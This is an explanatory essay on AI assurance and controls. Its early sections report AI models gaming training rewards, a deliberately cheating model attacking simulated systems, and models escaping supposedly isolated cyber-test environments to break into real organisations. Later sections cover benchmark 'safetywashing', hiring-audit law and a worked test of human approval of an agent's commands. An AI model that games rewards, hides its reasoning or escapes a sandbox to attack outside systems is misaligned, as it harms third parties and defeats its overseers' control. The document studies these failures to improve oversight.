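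Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether a simulation could detect a bad model. The company trained a model on 80 tasks that it could complete by cheating, then gave it simulated situations based partly on real incidents. The model tried to attack simulated computer systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

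This makes the public models' results more informative, because the simulations can distinguish at least one badly trained model from better ones. But Anthropic had made this model bad on purpose, and a model with subtler faults, or one that recognised it was in a simulation, might still pass.

### Safety benchmarks and general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets researchers compare models. Developers often report higher scores on safety benchmarks as evidence that a new model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether those scores measure safety or just rise with the model's general ability.

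The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these into one ability score for each model, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

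| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
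| Sycophancy | It is less likely to repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A developer could improve its scores on the first three in the table by training a larger model, without doing any new safety work. Going by the last row, the same model would probably also know more about biological weapons. A developer that reported only the first three scores could therefore truthfully announce progress on "safety" while one of the main dangers grew. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

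A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer medical myths is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures safety well. The models they tested ranged from very small to fairly large, so general ability probably explains less of the difference between two leading models of similar size.

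In one case the mathematics shows why the numbers mislead. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with frequency a, the score is:

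Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and its stated confidence is 90 per cent. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.09. Another model is right 95 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence is only 80 per cent. Its confidence is off by 15 points, but its score is better, at 0.07, because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on calibration error had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

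Developers sometimes misuse a benchmark despite its creators' warnings. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions mostly reflect general ability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a measure of safety.

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should publish its correlation with general ability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) made a broader criticism in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical and social shortcomings, as well as problems with what can be concluded from the scores. They recommend using established risk management methods, stating what a benchmark cannot measure, and connecting its score to harm in the world. A benchmark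 could pass Ren and colleagues' test and still not meet the last recommendation, since a score can be independent of general ability without predicting harm.

### A safety case for training

Developers can also discover problems before a model is finished. A safety case, the kind of structured argument that failed on the Nimrod, could cover a training run as well as a release. Its main claim might be that training will not teach the model to cheat. The developer would then have to show that each training task rewards only the intended work, that monitors detect cheating, and that reviewers act on what the monitors find.

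Anthropic's account of its own training does not use the term "safety case", but it includes evidence on all of these claims, much of it unfavourable. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them, including tasks that a model could cheat on and tasks that did not work. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the monitors as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use too long. Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

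Unlike the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, some of these findings led Anthropic to stop work. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. During the April freeze, faulty tasks could not return until they had been fixed and certified again. Anthropic believes this work may have prevented worse incidents later, but it was still planning an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it published its account.

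A safety case for training would also need regular revision. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that its Astra model's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. A developer that relied on reading a model's reasoning to catch cheating would need other evidence.

### Test environments that nobody had checked

Developers often switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users when they measure how well a model can hack. The test is then safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations during tests run by Irregular, a security start-up that worked for all four.

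Everyone involved appears to have assumed that the tests were isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that its Claude models were told they had no internet access. The machines were online, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. OpenAI described Irregular's tests as "intended to be isolated from the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular had also invented a target company whose name matched a real website, which someone could have discovered by looking up the name.

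It is less clear whose job it was to check. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It decided to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible after an accident, but an assurance system needs to assign responsibility for these checks in advance.

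The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April. The company found them in late July, and only because OpenAI's disclosure of a separate incident prompted it to review its own tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These six runs affected three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

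Anthropic had previously reviewed only a sample of most test records, and sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, rising to about 47 per cent with a random 10 per cent. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run would have taken a few seconds and could have exposed the open connection.

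Strictly speaking, this was policy–practice decoupling, because the rule required the machines to be isolated and they were not. But it lasted, as cargo-cult compliance does, because people relied on a written record that the control was in place, in this case the instructions, and did not test the control.

The mistake was more serious because all four developers used the same contractor. A regulator might have counted their outside tests as four separate checks, when one company's misconfigured system was behind all of them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes Irregular confirming that the breaches were all part of the same issue and that it told the developers in late July.

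Irregular said that it took "immediate action" and resolved all known issues on its side. In a statement to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it emphasised that its error was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". This is a fair description of the models' behaviour, but a simple fault is easier to check for, which makes the failure of assurance look worse. Security experts criticised the company's later account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the account contained no new information and did not say how many incidents there had been. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests and promises a paper on the subject.

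Google disclosed its three breaches in September, although they had happened in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose them publicly because they did not harm the companies and the model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google did notify the companies, but if every developer had withheld public disclosure, other users of the same contractor would have depended on a private warning, and the public would not have known that the tests needed better controls. Outsiders have also had trouble getting information about a different incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that OpenAI did not release the logs he had asked for.

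The companies have since made several changes. According to Semafor's source, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new process for containing them. Google worked with Irregular to change its testing. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to:

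- verify the isolation before every test;
- confirm that the task is possible, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another;
- tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it what it supposedly cannot do;
- monitor the test as it runs and stop it if the model goes beyond its limits.

Experts disagree about how new the problem is. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during a test was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, thought the industry probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt's view fits Irregular's case better, because engineers have long known how to check whether a machine is online. Fredrikson's view fits the Hugging Face incident, because the models there escaped from a closed environment, as The Record points out.

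### New York's law on hiring algorithms

The incidents have strengthened calls for the law to require outside checks, and New York City has already tried this with hiring software. The city's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers tools that score or rank job candidates. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

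The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

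A ratio close to 1 does not prove that a tool is fair. A program that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group but would be useless for finding good employees. A program that selected less qualified women over the best-qualified ones could also score 1. The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it may not reveal discrimination by age or disability.

The city's rules let employers share an audit that combines their records, which can also hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. At the other employers, the tool selects 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women. In the combined data, it selects 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, and the ratio rises to 0.95. The first employer could publish this result even though its own female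 candidates were half as likely to be selected as the men.

The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit may leave out data from certain periods as long as it discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list difficulties with data reliability, the choice of metrics and the groups the law covers. They work for Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law, so they know the audits well but have a commercial interest in them.

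Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and those that do have considerable discretion to decide whether the law applies. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, so an employer can argue that its recruiters make up their own minds. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

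Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

Enforcement has not made up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's consumer protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Better enforcement could address the missing audits and notices, but it would not make an impact ratio a better measure of fairness.

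### What the newer rules ask auditors to examine

Under the rules for the largest AI models, the developer often writes the standard it must meet. An auditor can check conformity (whether the developer followed its own safety framework) or adequacy (whether the framework would prevent the harm). A developer with a weak framework can easily pass a conformity check.

New York State's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to hire an outside auditor. Mondaq reports that the Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

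The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They make this assessment themselves, but they also agree to have independent outsiders test their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

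The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Each body would have chosen its own way of judging risk, so an audit could have gone beyond the developer's promises. The audit's value would have depended on how strict the body was, and developers would have had a reason to choose a lenient one. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another Californian bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report misconduct, but enrolment would not have settled what an auditor must examine.

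At the White House in September 2026, six technology companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord that is not legally enforceable. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Measure | Who checks | Conformity or adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | The developer, with reports to the state | Mainly conformity, with no required outside audit |
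| EU code of practice | The developer for its framework, outsiders for some models | Both, but the developer judges its own framework |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | A private body approved by the state | Adequacy, by that body's own standard |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | Enrolled auditors | Neither, since it regulates auditors |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Conformity, if the auditor only checks the company's internal controls |

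None of these measures clearly requires an independent auditor to judge whether a developer's framework meets a public standard. The laws may also not cover the incidents that most concern the public. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune after another incident involving OpenAI's agents that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI was developing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, but Johnston thought it would not go far enough.

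### The case for starting with what auditors can check

Defenders of conformity audits can argue that nobody yet knows how to judge adequacy reliably. Researchers are still debating what safety benchmarks measure, and developers describe their own tests as immature. An auditor who had to decide whether a framework was good enough would often be giving a personal opinion, which a developer could challenge in court and another auditor might contradict. Feffer and colleagues read the public comments to NIST and found that even companies experienced in red-teaming had asked for more concrete guidance.

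Conformity audits can also prevent harm. If a developer promises to verify that every test environment is offline, an auditor can ask for the results and repeat the check. That promise concerns the connection itself rather than a document about it, and auditing it could have caught Irregular's mistake. Public audits also give researchers something to criticise. Without Local Law 144, Wright and colleagues would have had no missing reports to count, and legislators elsewhere would know less about how employers respond to this kind of law.

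This is a good reason to begin with conformity, but a weaker reason to stop there. If a developer's only legal risk comes from breaking its own promises, its lawyers will advise it to promise less, and the framework will become easier to follow and less useful. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a few specific promises from every developer, starting with those that an auditor can test directly. They would also need to decide who is covered, a choice that New York City left to the companies.

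## How to tell a working control from an empty one

Changing how auditors are paid, as in Gujarat, makes them more willing to report a fault, but someone still has to run a test that can reveal one. The table sets out a five-step procedure and applies it to the approval step from the first section, where a night-shift employee approves every command of an AI agent that repairs servers.

| Step | Answer for the approval step | Method |
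|---|---|---|
| Name the harm and the route to it | The agent deletes the customer database after misreading a fault report or obeying a planted instruction | Threat modelling, review of past incidents |
| State how the control interrupts that route | The approver sees that a command would delete data and refuses it | A written argument with objections beside it |
| Say what would show the control failing | An approver accepts a command that would delete data | A limit set in advance |
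| Try to produce that observation | A tester plants harmful requests that cannot run | Simulated attack, trial removal |
| Decide what happens if it appears | The agent loses permission to delete until a new design passes | A named person with authority to act |

The company should settle the fifth step before it starts the fourth, because managers under pressure can usually find a reason to carry on after a bad result.

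### Naming the harm and the route

Some of the best field evidence for threat modelling comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Until 2017 it relied mainly on vendors' products that met city and industry guidelines. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues report the results of teaching 25 of its staff a method called Center of Gravity. An employee writes down an objective, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one that all the others depend on. The employee then works out what that asset does, what it needs to function, and who or what could take those things away. Finally, the employee plans a defence against each threat.

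Each of the 25 employees attended a one-hour class and spent another hour applying the method to their own job. Together they proposed 147 defences, 64 per cent of them new to the organisation. Over the next 120 days, the proposals that Cyber Command adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and led it to fix three faults in public web servers. Twenty employees were still using the method after 30 days.

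The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those intrusions the old defences would have stopped. In his slides, Stevens also lists "demand characteristics" as a limitation, meaning that participants may have told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. That bias is less likely to explain the blocked attacks. Two hours per person is not much time, but the instructor had formal training in threat modelling and had spent four days watching the staff work.

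A threat model can also become a long list of minor problems. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The latter group finished sooner and found more medium- and low-priority threats. A team looking for empty controls should probably use the slower technique, because the team needs to know about the serious harms first.

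For AI products, existing threat modeling methods are weakest on the kind of threat that makes the approval step fail. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three methods, and all three scored lowest on socio-technical threats, which arise from the way people and technology work together. A tired employee who trusts the agent's summary is one such threat, so the company may have to add it to the threat model without much help from the method.

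A team can check its threat model against past incidents. For each incident or near miss, the team lists the controls that should have stopped it and records whether each one was in place, operated and had any effect. The Senate staff's account of the Target breach does roughly this, and it shows that the malware detector worked but the response to its alerts did not. The exercise takes a few hours if the logs exist, but it covers only routes that somebody has already used. There seems to be no good evidence on whether companies that do it have fewer incidents.

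### Stating how the control works

The second step takes one sentence. For human approval, it might read: "When the agent proposes a command that would delete customer data, the approver notices and refuses, so the command does not run." Writing this sentence makes it clear that the control depends on the approver being able to notice such a command, which is not stated in "a person approves every action."

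The team should then write the objections beside the sentence, as Hawkins recommends for safety cases. Here, the objections are that the approver sees only the agent's summary, has hundreds of other requests to handle, and may get the blame when a refusal delays a repair. The team either answers each objection with evidence or marks it as open. This takes very little effort, but it depends on somebody being willing to object, and the evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is poor. The objections are still useful because the tester can use them to decide what to test. In this case, the tester should write requests with harmless-looking summaries and plant some of them late in the shift.

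The third step requires an observation that a useless control would produce and a working one would not. Reviewers approving harmful commands would qualify, but a gap in the approval log would not, because the log can be complete whether or not the control works. The company can set a limit in advance, such as requiring reviewers to stop at least 45 of 50 harmful commands.

### Fifty planted requests

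In this example, with illustrative figures, a human approves every action the agent takes, so the audit figure is 100 per cent. Over a month, a tester plants 50 harmful requests among the ordinary ones, and reviewers stop five. The system discards all 50 whatever the reviewers decide, so none is carried out.

The measured detection rate is therefore 10 per cent. This is consistent with the audit figure because the auditor counted how many of the agent's actions had an approval, while the tester counted how many harmful requests were refused.

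With only 50 requests, a standard method gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 21.8 per cent for the true rate. The interval is wide, but even its upper end is far below the company's limit. Narrowing it to two percentage points either side would take nearly 900 planted requests and would not change the decision.

A common response would be to add a second approver. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and judges independently, the chance that at least one of them stops a harmful request is:

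1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

The real figure would probably be lower, because both reviewers read the same summary. The audit figure would still be 100 per cent, and the log would list twice as many names.

Suppose instead that the company shows reviewers which records a command will change, and asks for approval only when a command cannot be undone. It plants 50 new requests and reviewers stop 45, a detection rate of 90 per cent with an interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. The new design only just meets the limit, and the true rate may be well below 90 per cent.

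The tester should also count the harmless requests that reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100 per cent and leave the servers broken. Sending 50 requests to two employees provides less information than sending one each to 50 employees, because one careless person can produce half the failures, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

Security teams call this kind of test control validation. Commercial tools run harmless versions of known attack techniques against a company's network and record whether the defences block them. A thorough test continues until a person responds. At Target, a tester could have triggered the malware detector with a harmless file and timed how long the security centre in Minneapolis took to act.

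The San Diego phishing trial and Anthropic's study of planted commands used the same idea. Both are good evidence that validation can expose an empty control, but neither measured whether organisations that validate their controls have fewer breaches.

### When nothing fails

If the reviewers had stopped all 50 requests, the measured failure rate would be zero, but the true rate might not be. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

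(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest plausible p is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After zero failures in 50 trials, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent. It needs about 300 trials without a failure to claim a rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

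Both the interval and the rule of three assume that the tester's requests resemble a random sample of what the reviewers will face. That can be roughly true of accidents if the tester copies the agent's real mistakes, but it is false for an attacker, who chooses which requests to make.

Suppose reviewers stop every harmful request except those that hide a deletion inside a routine backup command, and that one in 200 possible harmful requests has this form. A random sample of 300 harmful requests has about a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. The company would then see no failures and correctly conclude that reviewers miss fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests, but an attacker who discovers the backup trick would still get through every time.

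The company needs a different test for attackers. It can show a skilled tester what the approver sees, let the tester search for a request that gets through, and record how long the search takes. If the tester finds none in a week, the company knows only that this tester could not find one in that time, and it cannot calculate a failure rate from that result. Restricting the agent's permissions is safer than relying on such a test when the harm is as serious as losing the database.

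### Taking a control away

Another way to test a control is to stop using it for a while. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) reports a trial on a construction project with about 80 workers, who were supposed to fill in a "Take 5" card before starting a task. The card had 11 boxes to tick and a table for hazards and controls. Site managers enforced the cards for two weeks, then made them optional, banned them, and made them optional again. Throughout, a researcher visited the site and counted signs of careful behaviour, such as checking equipment and looking out for colleagues.

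| Phase | Cards completed |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | About 100 a month |
| Enforced | 101 a day |
| Optional | 8.7 a day |
| Banned | None reported |
| Optional again | 11.0 a day |

The researchers found no difference in careful behaviour between the phases. They never saw a worker change a plan because of a card, although workers changed plans after looking at the site or talking to a colleague. Many workers had filled in their cards before they arrived, and one had completed an entire booklet in advance. Workers often said the cards were useful, but for other people or other jobs. Experienced workers recommended them for novices but said they had learned from mentors themselves.

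The trial covered one site and did not measure accidents, which would have been too rare among 80 people to compare. It was also too short to show whether the cards teach novices anything over several years. The researchers' "emphatic" conclusion that Take 5 does not improve safety therefore goes further than the trial alone supports. But the cards written in advance make the result easy to believe, because a card a worker completes at breakfast cannot reflect a hazard at the site.

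Trial removal is easy and suits controls whose effects appear every day, such as forms, meetings and duplicate approvals. It is a poor test of a control against rare attacks. A company that switches off its firewall for a month and suffers no breach has learned almost nothing and taken a large risk. For the server-repair agent, the company could drop approval only for actions it can easily reverse, and count how often engineers have to reverse one.

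### Reasons and exceptions

Testing works better when an organisation keeps the reason for each rule beside the rule. A useful note states the harm, how it could happen, the date and result of the last test, and when the rule should end. For password expiry, it might read: "Limits how long a thief can use a password if nobody notices it was stolen. Review when we can detect stolen passwords." An agency with that note would have known what to reconsider when NIST changed its advice.

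Shabad, a security manager writing for the professional body ISC2, asks whether the people bound by a control can explain which failure it prevents. He describes a payment company where engineers waited up to six weeks for permission to set up a test environment, even though there was enough capacity. They shared environments, delayed tests or tested outside the approved systems, while the company remained formally compliant. Shabad matched the level of approval to how critical the environment was and automated the low-risk approvals. He reports that exception requests fell by 65 per cent within three months.

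This figure is self-reported, comes from one organisation and has no comparison group. Requests would probably also fall once low-risk cases no longer needed a person's approval, so the figure is not evidence that explaining a rule makes people follow it. Shabad writes that people bypassed some of his controls because compliance took too much effort, even though the reasons for them were perfectly clear.

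He suggests watching whether exception requests and the effort of enforcement fall over time. These trends can show that a control gets in the way of work, but not that it protects anything. The night-shift approvals would score very well on his measures because clicking "approve" is so easy that nobody needs a workaround. Exception data are therefore better for choosing which controls to examine than for judging whether they work.

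Allowing justified exceptions also eases Wijen's trade-off between strict compliance and results, because a team can use a better method where the rule does not fit. A team requesting an exception should name the harm the rule is meant to prevent, explain how the alternative prevents it, and name someone responsible. The exception should have an end date. If ten teams ask for the same exception, the rule probably needs to change.

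### Retiring controls

Safety researchers have studied what happens when organisations never remove anything. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the prevention of injury. Rae and colleagues had earlier used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer.

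*Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises how that earlier study explained the growth of clutter. Organisations duplicate an activity, apply a rule to people it does not concern, or specify a simple precaution in too much detail. An accident usually prompts a new rule, while few events prompt anyone to remove an old one. *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) describes a company that required drivers to submit a form with their route and planned breaks. A few years later, the company installed equipment that let an operations centre monitor every vehicle around the clock, but it kept the form.

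Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups and visited 11 construction sites to work out which activities organisations should repair and which they should remove. They call an activity "conditional" clutter if it could be useful but is badly designed, delivered or used, and "pure" clutter if it rests on a false assumption or has outlived its purpose. The approval step is conditional clutter, because reviewers could catch harmful commands if they had better information and fewer requests. The drivers' form looks more like pure clutter. These categories depend on practitioners' opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether any activity prevented injuries.

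Provan proposes asking three questions about every safety activity: what it contributes, what evidence makes people confident that it does, and whether everyone concerned agrees. At one mine, managers told him that their pre-start cards worked because people filled them in. He and the staff went through about 8,000 cards from one month and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, and the worker did the job anyway.

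Another of Provan's stories shows why a control that looks useless still needs examining. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted to drop a similar card because it was in English, which the workers did not speak. He found that the supervisors, who spoke English, sat down with each group, asked every worker about the job and wrote down the answers. He calls it the best pre-start conversation he had seen in 20 years. If the managers had removed the card without checking how it was used, they might have ended the conversation too.

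Lim, Lingard and colleagues warn in *Decluttering Safety* (2025) that the effects of removing supposed clutter "remain empirically untested" and that organisations could discard something protective. Provan says that in controlled experiments, workers took more safety precautions on their own initiative after managers removed unnecessary tasks, but he gives no figures. A company should therefore treat each removal as a trial, with a comparison group where possible and a set date for deciding whether to restore the control.

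Fear of blame is another obstacle. During the ban on Take 5 cards, one crew still filled them in before a risky, unfamiliar job, to protect themselves from blame if something went wrong. Provan says that about two-thirds of the people he asks are reluctant to remove an ineffective activity because of legal liability, and only a third because they think it might be protecting someone. A manager who retires a control should put the decision and the test results in writing, so that employees who stop using it are not held responsible for the decision.

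### Objections to testing

Validation can itself become a ritual, as happened with Take 5 cards, which probably grew out of simple advice to stop and think before a job. A tester may plant the same 50 requests every year until reviewers recognise them, or managers may reward high scores until everyone works for the score. Participants in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* asked for templates and checklists, which would help beginners but also make it easier to complete a threat model without thinking.

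Testing the test partly answers this objection, though it still depends on someone wanting to know whether the control works. The company can have somebody outside the team write new requests each time, and occasionally give the tester a control that it has broken on purpose. Researchers can do the same for threat modelling. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) describes scoring two tools by how many known flaws they found in two applications. A tool could still score well while producing many irrelevant threats, and an analyst has to judge whether a predicted threat matches a real flaw.

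Testing live controls can also cause the harm the controls are meant to prevent, as Irregular's tests did in 2026. In most cases the tester can avoid this by discarding planted commands before they run, checking the isolation before starting, and agreeing on when to stop. If that is still too dangerous, the tester can use a copy of the system, although the copy may differ from the original in a way that affects the result. Planting requests also deceives the staff. Managers should tell them that tests take place and use failures to improve the approval screen rather than to punish reviewers, because reviewers who expect punishment will start refusing everything or warning one another.

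A company with ten employees cannot do all this, and automation only partly solves the problem. *AegisShield* (2025) presents a tool that uses generative AI to produce a threat model from a description of an application in less than ten minutes. But some of the mappings in its output were hallucinated, and a small company without a specialist is the least likely to notice. Such a company can rely on specialists' rules for most risks and test only the one or two controls that protect what it could not do without. For example, it can test its backups by restoring one each quarter, which takes an afternoon and needs no statistics.

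The hardest objection to answer is that discretion makes evasion easier. An employee who may depart from a rule for a good reason can also invent one, and an auditor can check a fixed rule much more easily than a judgement. Giving each exception an end date, a named owner and approval from someone outside the team makes abuse more visible, but there is little evidence on how well these measures work. Shabad's figures don't help, because exception requests could also fall if people stopped asking. For controls against dishonest staff, such as the second signature on a large payment, a company may reasonably allow no exceptions, even if the rule is sometimes a nuisance.
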